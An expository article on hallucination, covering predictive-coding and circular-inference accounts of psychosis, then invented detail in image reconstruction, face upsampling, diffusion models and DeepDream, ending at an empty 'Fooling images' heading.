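An input of zero is different from an input with zero precision. If the senses reliably report that nothing is there, x is 0 with precision 3, and the estimate falls to 1. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes two ways that a person could hear a voice that isn't there. Either the expectation of a voice is too precise, or the brain gives too little precision to the silence that contradicts it. In the worked example, raising the expectation's precision from 1 to 9 moves the estimate from 1 to 3, and so does cutting the precision of the silence from 3 to one third. The percept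 is the same, but the precisions add up to 12 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, so someone reasoning correctly would be far less sure of the voice in the second case.

Rao and Ballard trained a three-level network on several thousand patches from five photographs. With feedback from the higher level, 28 of its 32 error cells responded less to long lines than to short ones. Only five did after the feedback was switched off. In anaesthetised monkeys, inactivating higher visual areas likewise reduced the suppression of responses in lower ones. Rao and Ballard accepted that inhibition between neighbouring cells in the same area might produce some of these effects without prediction from higher areas.

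They set their network's precisions by hand, giving errors from the image ten times the weight of errors from above, so the network did not have to judge how reliable its input was. It also settled on one best estimate and kept no record of how uncertain that estimate was. Later theorists looked for a biological basis for precision. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) names dopamine and acetylcholine as chemicals that probably signal it, depending on the system involved.

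### Training people to hear an absent tone

If an overweighted expectation can produce a percept, an experimenter should be able to cause hallucinations by teaching people what to expect. Psychologists had tried this long before predictive coding. Fry, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, review experiments going back to the first half of the twentieth century, in which people learned that one stimulus followed another and then reported the second when only the first appeared. One early experimenter found no effect, while in a later study up to 95 per cent of participants had at least one such hallucination.

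In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (2017), Powers, Mathys and Corlett added brain imaging and a mathematical model. On each trial, participants saw a checkerboard while white noise played, and reported whether they also heard a tone. The researchers had already measured how loud the tone had to be for each participant to detect it. Early in the session, the checkerboard usually came with a tone at this threshold, which taught participants to expect the two together. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, fainter tones and trials with no tone became more common. Participants showed their confidence by how long they held down the response button.

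The researchers recruited four groups so that they could separate hearing voices from being ill:

| Group | Hears voices | Diagnosed psychotic illness | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with voices | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| Patients without voices | No | Yes | 14 |
| Voice-hearers without illness | Daily | No | 15 |
| Controls | No | No | 15 |

The third group explained their voices in metaphysical terms and had no diagnosis. All four groups sometimes reported a tone during silence, but both groups of voice-hearers were five times more likely to do so and 25 to 30 per cent more confident when they did, according to PBS's *Anyone Can Be Trained to Hallucinate, and That's Teaching Scientists About Perception*. The groups detected threshold tones at similar rates and differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that participants would normally detect it a quarter of the time. Expectations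 should matter most in those conditions.

To explain these responses, Powers and colleagues fitted a model with three levels of belief: whether a tone is present on this trial, how strongly checkerboards are associated with tones, and how quickly that association is changing. A parameter, ν, set the weight of the expectation relative to the sound, with the two weighted equally at 1 and the expectation weighted more above 1. If ν is read as a simple ratio of weights, a 60 per cent expectation of a tone, combined with silence, would give a 30 per cent belief that a tone is present when ν is 1 and a 45 per cent belief when ν is 3.

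The fitted ν was higher in voice-hearers than in other participants, regardless of diagnosis, and people with a higher ν were also more confident that the tones they imagined were real. Participants with psychosis, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to notice that the link between checkerboard and tone had become unreliable.

### Did they hear it or only report it?

A person who expects a tone might press "yes" without hearing anything. Brain imaging gives some evidence that participants did hear one, because the regions that responded to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence. The groups also did not differ in the part of the model that converts beliefs into button presses. However, a standard analysis of the responses showed that voice-hearers were less sensitive to the tones and more inclined to say "yes".

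Fry and colleagues raise the same doubt about earlier work. One experimenter told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged the colour of a screen accurately while tones played. These participants reported more conditioned hallucinations than people in a similar study without this threat, but Fry and colleagues could not tell whether the incentive had changed what participants saw or what they were willing to report.

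The expectation may not come from the task. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* points out that patients who hallucinate report more signals even in tasks where a sound is present on exactly half the trials throughout, which leaves no misleading association to learn. The study treated a strong prior as slow learning, because a slow learner holds on to old beliefs despite new evidence, but its simulations of slow learners failed to meet the criteria for a promising explanation. A bias that people bring to the experiment might be a better explanation. However, anyone who learned normally would lose that bias during the task, and the patients apparently do not.

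### Strong priors or weak ones

Many researchers had argued that psychosis results from expectations that are too weak. In what Sterzer and colleagues call the canonical account, the brain gives too little precision to its expectations, too much to its sensory signals, or both. Ordinary events then produce large prediction errors, which make the events seem significant and in need of an explanation. That explanation may become a delusion.

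Several findings fit this account. People with psychosis tend to be less susceptible to visual illusions that depend on expectations, though not every study has found this. They are worse at following a smoothly moving target with their eyes but better at tracking it when it changes direction unpredictably. Their brain responses differ less between predictable and unpredictable stimuli, and they fail to dampen the sensations caused by their own actions.

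The last finding suggests how weak expectations could cause someone to hear a voice. Predictive coding treats corollary discharge, the signal that marks an action as one's own, as a prediction of the sensations the action will cause. If that prediction is too imprecise, the person's inner speech may seem to come from someone else. The content of the voice would then come from the person's own thoughts, which the prediction failed to suppress. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* reports some evidence that people with more severe hallucinations find it harder to predict their own speech, but describes it as inconsistent.

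The tone experiment is the main evidence on the other side. Sterzer and colleagues also cite a study of patients with schizophrenia in which those with worse hallucinations relied more on expectation when judging sounds. Amphetamine, which releases dopamine, induced the same bias, and the size of the bias was strongly related to the amount of dopamine released in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* examined the question in more than 800 adolescents and young adults. Those who reported more faces and speech in degraded images and sounds had more psychotic-like symptoms and were more often at high clinical risk of psychosis. The paper's preferred explanation is that they gave too much weight to expectations of faces and speech, but its results cannot exclude other explanations.

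### Different levels of the hierarchy

A brain with many levels could have weak expectations at some and strong ones at others. Sterzer and colleagues describe a study of healthy volunteers who used prior knowledge to make sense of ambiguous pictures. Volunteers prone to hallucinations relied more on this knowledge for both the gist and the details of a picture, while those prone to delusions relied on it less for the details.

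*Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task-Dependent Signatures* reports a similar division. When a cue indicated what to expect, participants more prone to psychosis gave it greater weight, although the stimuli were equally ambiguous for everyone. The influence of what they had just seen or chosen was also altered, more generally. The paper interprets these results to mean that weak expectations about simple features can coexist with strong beliefs about what a cue means.

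The source of an expectation may matter as much as its level. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* separates expectations taught during an experiment from those people already hold, such as a general readiness to hear speech in noise. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that strong and weak expectations could both contribute to the same hallucinated voice. A strong expectation of speech would turn noise in the auditory system into words, and a weak prediction of one's own actions would make the words seem to come from somebody else.

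These proposals reconcile the findings, but if precision can be high or low at each level and in each sense, the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. Sterzer and colleagues themselves warn that an overly flexible theory would be of little use. To test theirs, researchers would need to specify in advance which level a task measures, but the boundary between perception and thought is disputed.

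### Why expectations might gain weight

Vin, Galbraith and colleagues (2026), in *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders*, propose that the brain relies too heavily on expectations because it is compensating for a poor sensory signal. They review visual hallucinations in disorders ranging from Charles Bonnet syndrome, where the damage is obvious, through dementia with Lewy bodies, to psychosis, where any sensory fault is much harder to find. Dementia with Lewy bodies is a progressive disease in which clumps of protein build up in the brain, and up to 90 per cent of patients have visual hallucinations at some stage.

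The compensation would often be useful, but it does not explain why only a minority of people with poor sight hallucinate. Vin and colleagues suggest that this minority may have failed to make another compensation, which is to release more acetylcholine and so give sensory signals more weight.

The visions of Charles Bonnet syndrome reportedly ease when patients close their eyes. On one explanation, a failing eye sends the brain an unreliable signal, with almost no precision, whereas a closed eye provides a precise input of zero, which is good evidence that there is nothing to see. If this is right, removing a bad signal entirely can be better than keeping what is left of it.

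Treatments based on these ideas are at an early stage. In a placebo-controlled trial that Vin and colleagues describe, 16 people with Charles Bonnet syndrome had fewer hallucinations after weak electrical stimulation intended to calm the visual cortex. Those whose visual cortex was more excitable beforehand benefited more. The evidence for treating the syndrome by raising acetylcholine comes from a few individual cases.

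In *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, Dolcini (2025) doubts that one mechanism will explain every hallucination. Abnormal activity in early sensory areas accounts well for geometric patterns but poorly for a detailed scene with a theme. Mistaking one's own thoughts for someone else's explains why a voice seems alien but not why it sounds vivid. Predictive accounts combine these two explanations, but Dolcini prefers to treat hallucinations as related experiences that may need different explanations.

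### Circular inference

Circular inference, a theory developed by Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève, explains how a brain could count its own expectations as evidence. Most long-distance connections in the cortex are excitatory, and they run in both directions. A lower area might send a higher one weak evidence of a voice. This slightly raises the higher area's expectation of a voice, which it sends back down. If the lower area adds that expectation to the original evidence as if it were new information, it sends up a stronger signal, although no new sensory evidence has arrived.

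On this theory, inhibition in a healthy brain cancels the part of each message that repeats what the receiving area sent. If inhibition is too weak relative to excitation, that part remains and information loops between areas. In a descending loop, the brain treats a returning expectation as sensory evidence, so people see what they expect. An ascending loop has the opposite effect, making people expect what they see because the brain treats returning sensory evidence as an expectation. In Rao and Ballard's model, by contrast, inhibition subtracts a prediction to leave an error.

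The effect on confidence is easiest to calculate with log-odds. The log-odds of a hypothesis with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50 per cent. On this scale, Bayes' rule becomes addition: independent pieces of evidence each contribute an amount, and the total gives the final probability. Evidence worth 0.5 should move a reasoner from 50 to 62 per cent, but its effect grows if the reasoner counts it repeatedly:

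| Times counted | Total log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 95% |

A hint has become near certainty without any new evidence. In this theory, the initial signal or expectation determines what the person believes, and the repeated counting determines how firmly they believe it. The process needs something to start from, because zero counted six times is still zero, but a small fluctuation in nerve activity would be enough.

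### The fisher and the two lakes

Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, tested the theory on 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 matched controls. Participants judged which of two lakes a red fish had come from. They first saw two baskets, whose relative sizes showed which lake the fisher preferred. Then they saw the lakes, each with 50 red and black fish in opposite proportions. They answered on a scale from complete certainty about the left lake to complete certainty about the right.

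Suppose the right-hand basket is twice as large, and 60 per cent of the fish in the right lake are red, compared with 40 per cent in the left. The baskets give odds of 2 to 1 and the fish give odds of 3 to 2, so a correct reasoner multiplies them to get 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent probability for the right lake. A reasoner who counts the evidence from the fish six times gets about 96 per cent.

Trusting the fish too much cannot by itself produce that figure, because even with complete trust, adding 1 to the log-odds of the evidence should add no more than 1 to the log-odds of the answer. Many participants' answers rose more steeply than this, especially the patients'. Jardri and colleagues compared three models: simple Bayes, Bayes with adjustable trust in each source, and a circular model that also let each source count more than once. The circular model fitted best in both groups, even after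 a penalty for its extra parameters.

The patients were more confident overall than the controls and counted the sensory evidence far more times. They gave less weight to the baskets, perhaps partly because they had to remember them. When both lakes contained equal numbers of red and black fish, the fish gave no information, but the patients with the most extreme overcounting tended to choose one end of the scale or the other at random. A cautious person would have answered near the middle. In the model, this happens because the loops amplify tiny random fluctuations into certainty.

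Overcounting the sensory evidence was associated with more severe hallucinations and delusions, while overcounting expectations was associated with emotional withdrawal and similar symptoms. These correlations come from only 25 patients, but they fit poorly with the strong-prior account, which suggests that hallucinations should occur where expectations dominate. The two experiments may not conflict directly. Powers and colleagues asked people to detect a faint sound, whereas the fishing task asked for a judgement about clearly visible evidence, so it is a better test of reasoning than of perception.

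The controls also showed some circularity. *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits* used the same task, and the circular model again fitted best. The study found no link between overcounting and autism. *Circular inference in bistable perception* proposes that similar loops help healthy people see the Necker cube with certainty in one orientation, then in the other. Mild overcounting may therefore be common, and inhibition may normally keep it within limits.

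People can have vivid hallucinations without believing they are real, as in Charles Bonnet syndrome. Leptourgos, Fortier-Davy and colleagues (2020) observe in *Hallucinations Under Psychedelics and in the Schizophrenia Spectrum* that drug-induced visions can feel more real than ordinary sight, yet people usually know that the drug caused them. Hallucinations in schizophrenia are harder to tell from reality, partly because they occur unpredictably and without an obvious cause.

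### Counterparts in trained networks

Some of this theory has a clear counterpart in the neural networks behind current image and language programs. These networks store learned expectations in their weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, much as Rao and Ballard's algorithm adjusted the connections of their model.

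The resemblance to predictive coding weakens after training. A standard vision-language model passes its input up through the layers to produce each token, and no higher layer sends back a prediction for a lower one to check against the image. If the model is about to describe a dog that is not in the picture, the mismatch does not automatically produce an error signal, and the model does not keep revising its internal estimate until competing errors balance.

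A language model also has a loop, because its own words become part of its input. As in circular inference, the system's output returns as though it were information, but the mechanism is different. In Jardri and Denève's theory, the brain counts the same evidence several times. In a language model, a word chosen with a probability of 25 per cent, like "kidney" in the earlier example, enters the sequence without that probability attached, so later predictions don't take account of how uncertain the choice was.

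Attention weights resemble precision in that they set how much each position in the sequence contributes, but they are not estimates of how reliable an image is. They depend on how well vectors match, and training shapes them to improve the output. They are also relative, since in the standard design the weights in each attention head add up to one even when no position holds useful information.

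A network may still learn to give less confident answers when its input shows signs of being poor, such as blur, if its training rewards caution. Engineers can also design a network to output a variance alongside its estimate. But the standard design lacks an explicit quantity like πₓ, which would fall to zero when the image failed and make the answer less certain.

In the dark, the visual cortex remains connected to the eye, so an expected object can conflict with a reliable signal that nothing is visible. A vision-language model has no built-in equivalent of this signal when an image is missing. Unless the model has learned to treat the absence of image tokens as evidence, no signal contradicts its expectation.

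## Detail invented in reconstructed images, from 2000

In image processing, "hallucination" first referred to a useful technique. Surveillance cameras often record faces only a few pixels wide. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) described a program that enlarged such pictures by adding detail learned from other faces. From a few images of 12 by 16 pixels, it could produce one of 96 by 128, with 64 times as many pixels as each input. Baker and Kanade called the additional pixels "in effect, hallucinated".

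Earlier methods assumed little more than that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Baker and Kanade explained in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2000) that this makes the enlarged picture too smooth at high magnification. Their own program used a library of faces. For each point in the enlarged picture, it found the library face whose blurred version best matched the input there, and copied that face's fine pattern of light and dark. It then computed the picture that best fitted both the input, when shrunk, and the copied detail.

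With enough training examples, the program beat ordinary interpolation on nearly all of 100 test faces. It did worse than interpolation on a set of mostly outdoor photographs, where detail taken from faces didn't help. The library's 596 photographs showed only 278 people, so some of the copied detail may have come from other photographs of the person being tested, unless Baker and Kanade also removed those.

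They wrote of the enlarged pictures that "no new information has been added." But they expected that people asked whether they had seen a face before would be "much more confident" after viewing the enlargement, and counted this as an advantage. A witness shown such a picture would be surer for no good reason, because the added detail comes from other people's faces.

### The null space

For many cameras and scanners, mathematics can show exactly which parts of a picture the input leaves open. Let x be the list of true pixel values, H a matrix describing what the scanner does to them, and n the noise. The scanner then records

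y = Hx + n

The null space of H contains every change to x that H turns into zero. Adding such a change to x doesn't affect the measurement, so input constraint is zero in those directions. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for example, the scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, which are its patterns of coarse and fine variation. Any frequencies it skips to save time are in the null space.

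The smallest example has two pixels and a scanner that measures only their sum. The true values are (2, 8), so the scanner records 10. The prior favours (7, 3), which also adds up to 10. Any picture splits into a part that the scanner measures and a part in the null space:

| | Pixels | Measured part | Null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (2, 8) | (5, 5) | (−3, 3) |
| Reconstruction | (7, 3) | (5, 5) | (2, −2) |
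| Error | (5, −5) | (0, 0) | (5, −5) |

The reconstruction fits the measurement perfectly, although each pixel is wrong by 5. Only the prior favours one picture over the other.

The stated uncertainty can be wrong too. If the prior treats the pixels as independent, each with a variance of 2, measuring their sum reduces each variance to 1. The system then reports the first pixel as 7 with a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is five standard deviations away. The smaller variance makes the answer look better supported, but the error is in the difference between the pixels, which the measurement does not constrain.

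A weak measurement may be little better than none. Suppose the scanner also records the difference between the pixels, but multiplied by 0.01 and with noise of 0.1. Recovering the difference means multiplying the reading by 100, which turns the noise into an error of about 10, more than the true difference of 6. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a "generalised" null space, which also includes directions the scanner measures too weakly to recover reliably.

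### Hallucination maps

Bhadra and colleagues used this division to separate the prior's errors from other errors. They compute a null-space hallucination map by subtracting the true null-space part from the reconstructed one at each pixel, which gives (5, −5) in the example. The map excludes pixels where the reconstruction has no null-space part. A program that returned (5, 5) would add nothing to the measurement, so its map would be blank even though both pixels would be wrong by 3.

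They tried the maps on a simplified simulation of an MRI scanner that recorded a third of the usual data. A neural network called a U-Net had learned to repair such images from 2,500 scans of adult brains. They compared it with two methods that use no training images: total variation, which favours smooth areas with sharp edges, and deep image prior, which relies on the structure of an untrained network. The test images were 69 adult scans and 69 scans from a study of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery. The table gives each method's median similarity to the true image within the regions its hallucination maps marked, where 1 means identical:

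| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The trained network clearly outperformed the other two methods on brains like those in its training data. It lost that advantage on the children's scans, and in one example it added structures that the other methods did not. The children's scans also came from different machines, so the experiment cannot show whether age, surgery or equipment caused the decline.

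Simulated measurement errors also caused all three methods to produce one false structure. It appeared in an ordinary error map but not in the hallucination map, because the prior had not caused it.

A null-space map requires the true image, which a hospital does not have. The map for the measured part can be made without the true image, but that part is easier to correct anyway.

### Many faces for one small picture

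*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a face upsampler of the same name that can enlarge an image from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. Each input pixel then corresponds to 4,096 output pixels, so the small image leaves much of the detail in the large one undetermined.

Programs trained to minimise squared error produce blurred faces, because the output with the lowest expected error is the average of all the faces that would shrink to the same input. In the two-pixel case, if half of the objects with a sum of 10 are (2, 8) and half are (8, 2), the average is (5, 5), which never occurs. Choosing one of the real possibilities at random looks more realistic but doubles the expected squared error, from 9 to 18 per pixel. With the average, a viewer can at least see from the blur that detail is missing.

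PULSE produces a realistic face instead of an average of the possible ones. It starts from a random face produced by StyleGAN, a generative model trained on photographs. For 100 steps, it shrinks the face, compares the result with the input and adjusts the face to reduce the difference. Different starting points lead to faces of visibly different people that all shrink to the same small picture. When 40 people rated images enlarged eightfold, PULSE's faces scored 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best competing method. PULSE's larger pictures even scored better than the real ones on an automatic measure of naturalness.

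Menon and colleagues noticed that the program was biased when they used it on photographs from outside their test set. They first checked whether it failed to find a match more often for people of colour. Its success rate was lowest for Black faces, at 79.2 per cent, but next lowest for white faces, at 83.4 per cent, so this did not seem to be the main cause. Starting the search from different points made no apparent difference either. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 72.6 per cent of the faces it generated were white. When the input does not determine a person's features, a program that relies on StyleGAN will tend to supply those of a white person.

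### Tumours added and removed

A network can also invent detail that contradicts its input. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to convert Flair MRI scans into T1 scans, which show the same tissue with different contrast. Tumours were visible in the Flair scans.

One of the networks, CycleGAN, learns from unpaired collections of the two types of scan. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish CycleGAN's output from real T1 scans, while CycleGAN learns to make this difficult. If none of the real T1 scans contains a tumour, the discriminator can use any tumour in the output to identify the image as generated. CycleGAN must also be able to convert its output back into the original scan, but this does not guarantee a faithful translation, because a network can encode the information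 it needs for the reverse conversion elsewhere in the image.

Cohen and colleagues used 1,700 simulated brain slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the percentage of T1 training scans with tumours from 0 to 100 in 11 levels and trained three kinds of network at each level. They used a separate classifier to detect tumours in the translated test scans. As the percentage rose, the classifier detected tumours in more of CycleGAN's translations, whether or not the original slice had one. CycleGAN erased real tumours at 0 percent and added false ones at 100 percent.

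The classifier was only 80 per cent accurate, so its individual diagnoses are doubtful, but it was the same for every network, so its errors cannot explain the trend. A network trained on matched pairs of scans with a discriminator was more stable, and one trained only to minimise the error in each pixel was the least biased. Even that network failed on tumours if its training data contained none. Cohen and colleagues called their example a caricature and advised against using translated images for diagnosis.

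The false content in this experiment came from CycleGAN's training objective, not from the null space. The scan constrained the answer, but the objective rewarded outputs that violated that constraint.

### Diffusion models without an input

Since about 2020, diffusion models have largely replaced the kind of generator that PULSE used. During training, a program adds noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Each step depends on the score, the direction in which the probability of the image rises fastest:

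s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

Images from a model that runs without any input don't represent a particular patient or scene, but they can still be impossible. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a model on images with three columns, where the first could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5 per cent of the generated images did.

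To find the cause, they trained a model on single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the model's 100 million samples fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. Adding training data or moving the clusters further apart made this rarer.

When little noise remains, a value of 1.4 should move towards 1 and a value of 1.6 towards 2, so the correct direction flips abruptly at 1.5. The network learned a smooth curve instead of this jump, which left some samples between 1 and 2. These samples disappeared when Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the true score, which is good evidence that smoothing caused them, at least for numbers. For the shapes, the evidence is a plot of the network's internal activity, in which images with two squares lay between groups of ordinary images.

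The same process might explain the extra fingers in generated pictures of hands. A model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands still produced some hands with six to eight fingers, so hidden or partly visible hands in the training data cannot fully explain the error.

Errors that are not apparent in the finished image may be detectable in the steps that produced it. At each step the model predicts the final image, and for impossible images this prediction keeps changing late in the process. Filtering images by how much the prediction varied removed 95 per cent of the impossible shape images and kept 95 per cent of the valid ones. For images of hands, it removed 80 per cent of the impossible ones and kept 81 per cent of the valid ones. The filter detects images unlike the training data, so it offers no obvious protection against a reconstructed liver that looks normal but does not match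 the patient's.

### Measuring invented detail

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artefacts, which people can often spot in the reconstruction alone, from plausible but false details, which can be detected only by comparison with the truth. Common scores measure average error, realism or agreement with the measurement, so they do not directly show whether an individual detail is false.

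Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, give an example from computed tomography (CT). A network that enlarged a CT image fourfold drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one, and added a structure resembling plaque. Such errors barely affect a score averaged over the whole image. Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, therefore compare small patches of the restored image with a fully sampled reference. For each band of spatial frequencies they calculate

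FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the two patches expressed as frequencies, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. The result is 1 where the patches match and near 0 where they are unrelated. Even faithful patches disagree at the highest frequencies, which are mostly noise, so the method flags a patch only if the disagreement starts below a preset frequency limit. Experts can set this limit using known hallucinations, but a stricter limit also produces more false alarms.

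Unlike hallucination maps, this method works without the scanner's matrix, which developers may not have and which can be too large to analyse. It still needs a reference image, so it can test a program before hospitals use it but cannot check a new patient's accelerated scan.

Other researchers use a metric, described in *CHEM* (2025), that measures how far the distribution of reconstructed images is from a reference distribution without hallucinations. This can show that a model is prone to inventing detail, but *CHEM* argues that many users also need to know where in the image the risk is high.

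### What can reduce it

Reconstruction programs built on diffusion models often alternate between two steps. The first makes the image more realistic, and the second, called the data-consistency step, brings it back into agreement with the measurement. Suppose the first step proposes (8, 4) in the two-pixel example. The pixels add up to 12, but the measured sum is 10, so the data-consistency step subtracts 1 from each, giving (7, 3). This corrects the sum but leaves the difference at 4, and repeating the data-consistency step would change nothing.

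Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove a general limit on how accurate a reconstruction can be. They consider the feasible set, which contains every realistic object that could have produced a given measurement. If two pixels can each take any value from 0 to 10 and must add up to 10, this set runs from (0, 10) to (10, 0). Whichever of these answers a program gives, at least one other possible object differs from it by 5 or more in each pixel.

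The theorem covers any program, including a diffusion model, whose reconstructions are realistic, fit the measurement and differ little from one another. For some objects, such a program must invent details up to about half the width of the feasible set. The theorem does not establish how often such objects occur, and for typical patients the prior may be right. Training with added noise does not remove the limit, because the limit also applies to programs whose reconstructions are too stable.

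The theorem does not rule out a program that returns widely differing reconstructions. Many researchers run a diffusion model repeatedly and map how much each pixel varies. Such a map can warn of detail that is uncertain under the model, but the model's mistakes carry over to the map. If the first pixel's true value is 2 and every run puts it between 6 and 8, the map will still show low uncertainty there. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such maps can present hallucinations as high-confidence features.

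Another way to estimate the feasible set (the images consistent with a given measurement) is to search a collection of real images for ones that differ greatly but would produce the same measurement within the noise. This method doesn't rely on a generative model, and it shows how much the scanner's measurement leaves undetermined. The estimate tends to be too small, because no collection includes every rare abnormality.

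More measurements help only if they give information about the part of the image in the null space. Recording the sum of the two pixels a thousand times would leave their difference unknown, but adding one accurate reading of the first pixel would determine both values. An MRI scanner would have to record frequencies it had skipped.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial program for accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, yet 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. These artefacts were not necessarily all invented anatomy, but in two patients new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Doctors ruled out lesions there by checking other scans from the same examinations.

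## Image classifiers that recognise objects in noise, from 2013

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of its labels, such as cat or dog. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its top label. From 2013 onwards, researchers searched for the pictures that produce the strongest responses in classifiers. Many of these pictures look like noise or abstract patterns to people, but the classifiers label them with confidence close to 100%.

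### Activation maximisation

In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman used a technique called activation maximisation to find out what a classifier had learned about each class. Training changes a network's weights to suit the pictures. Activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and changes a picture to suit one unit of the network. If a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, the program looks for

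x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λ‖x‖²

The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The program starts from a blank or random image. At each step it calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the total, and adjusts the pixel values slightly to increase the total.

Suppose a unit takes two pixels as input and computes 3x₁ − x₂. With λ at 0.5, the search ends at the image (3, −1), which is a copy of the unit's weights. In a deep network the image copies the weights less directly, because the gradient changes as the image changes, but what appears still comes from the trained weights. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, note that the 2013 images contained recognisable pieces of their classes, such as dogs' faces, foxes' ears and the handles of cups.

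### DeepDream

In 2015 the Google researchers Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka presented DeepDream, which applies the same technique to a whole layer of units. It increases

½ Σ aᵢ(x)², summed over the units in the layer

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a photograph and a layer of the network.
2. Run the photograph through the network and record the activation of each unit in that layer.
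3. Calculate which pixel changes would increase these activations, weighting each unit by its present activation.
4. Change the pixels slightly in that direction.
5. Run the altered picture through the network and repeat from step 2.

If a cloud activates a dog unit at 2 and a ship unit at 1, the dog unit has twice the weight in step 3. The altered cloud resembles a dog slightly more, so the dog unit's activation rises and its weight grows again. As in circular inference, a faint resemblance becomes strong because the system's output returns as input. An ordinary classifier processes the picture only once and leaves it unchanged.

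DeepDream can draw only what the network's units respond to. Many classifiers are trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that dogs and cats are over-represented in it. A network trained on ImageNet is therefore likely to develop many units that respond to animals, and when DeepDream amplifies those units, it will fill clouds and leaves with animals. Lower layers respond to simpler features, so amplifying them produces lines and textures.

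### Simulating human hallucinations

Many different images can strongly activate the same unit, and most of them look unnatural. Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024) used this to imitate different kinds of human hallucination in *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*. They connected a classifier to a generator, a second network that produces realistic images. When the program uses the generator, it adjusts the generator's internal code instead of the pixels, which keeps the picture fairly natural.

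They varied three settings: the generator, which affected how realistic the image looked; the target unit, which determined whether the content depended on the photograph; and the layer, which determined whether the content consisted of whole objects or simple patterns.

| Simulated hallucination | Generator | Target chosen by | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, in Parkinson's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies | Yes | Experimenter | Highest |
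| Complex, in Charles Bonnet syndrome | Yes | Experimenter | Highest |
| Simple, in Charles Bonnet syndrome | Yes | Experimenter | Lower |
| Complex, after psychedelics | No | Photograph, as in DeepDream | Highest |
| Simple, after psychedelics | No | Photograph, as in DeepDream | Lower |

With the psychedelic settings for complex hallucinations, photographs of a mushroom and a flower took on shapes like fish and birds that still followed the original outlines.

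Suzuki and colleagues then interviewed 22 patients, 17 of whom could compare their hallucinations with the simulated images. All 17 chose images made with the generator. But the patients could also choose unaltered photographs, and for complex hallucinations most chose these or images the program had barely changed. On average, patients with Parkinson's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies chose images that had been altered for 3 steps out of a possible 1,000, and patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome chose images altered for about 19. Their choices confirm that the hallucinations look real, but images so close to the original photographs provide little evidence about how the brain produces hallucinations.

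In an online survey, 77 people who had recently taken a psychedelic drug usually chose images made without the generator. Suzuki and colleagues had planned for 200 participants, so they treat this result as exploratory. For complex hallucinations, the target was either fixed in advance or the single unit that responded most to the photograph, and the choice made little difference. Neither is how DeepDream chooses targets, so the survey did not test that method. Participants rated their complex hallucinations slightly above the midpoint for independence from the scene, whereas the simulation assumed that such hallucinations depend on the scene.

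The simulations model what hallucinations look like, and Suzuki and colleagues did not intend the settings to represent the diseases or drugs that cause them. An experimenter decides in advance that the simulated patient will see a flower. The classifier also lacks the feedback between levels that predictive coding requires, and the gradient calculation is only a loose substitute for it. The wake-sleep simulation of psychedelics comes closer to a mechanism, because its hallucinations result from changing the balance between signals inside the network.

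### Fooling images

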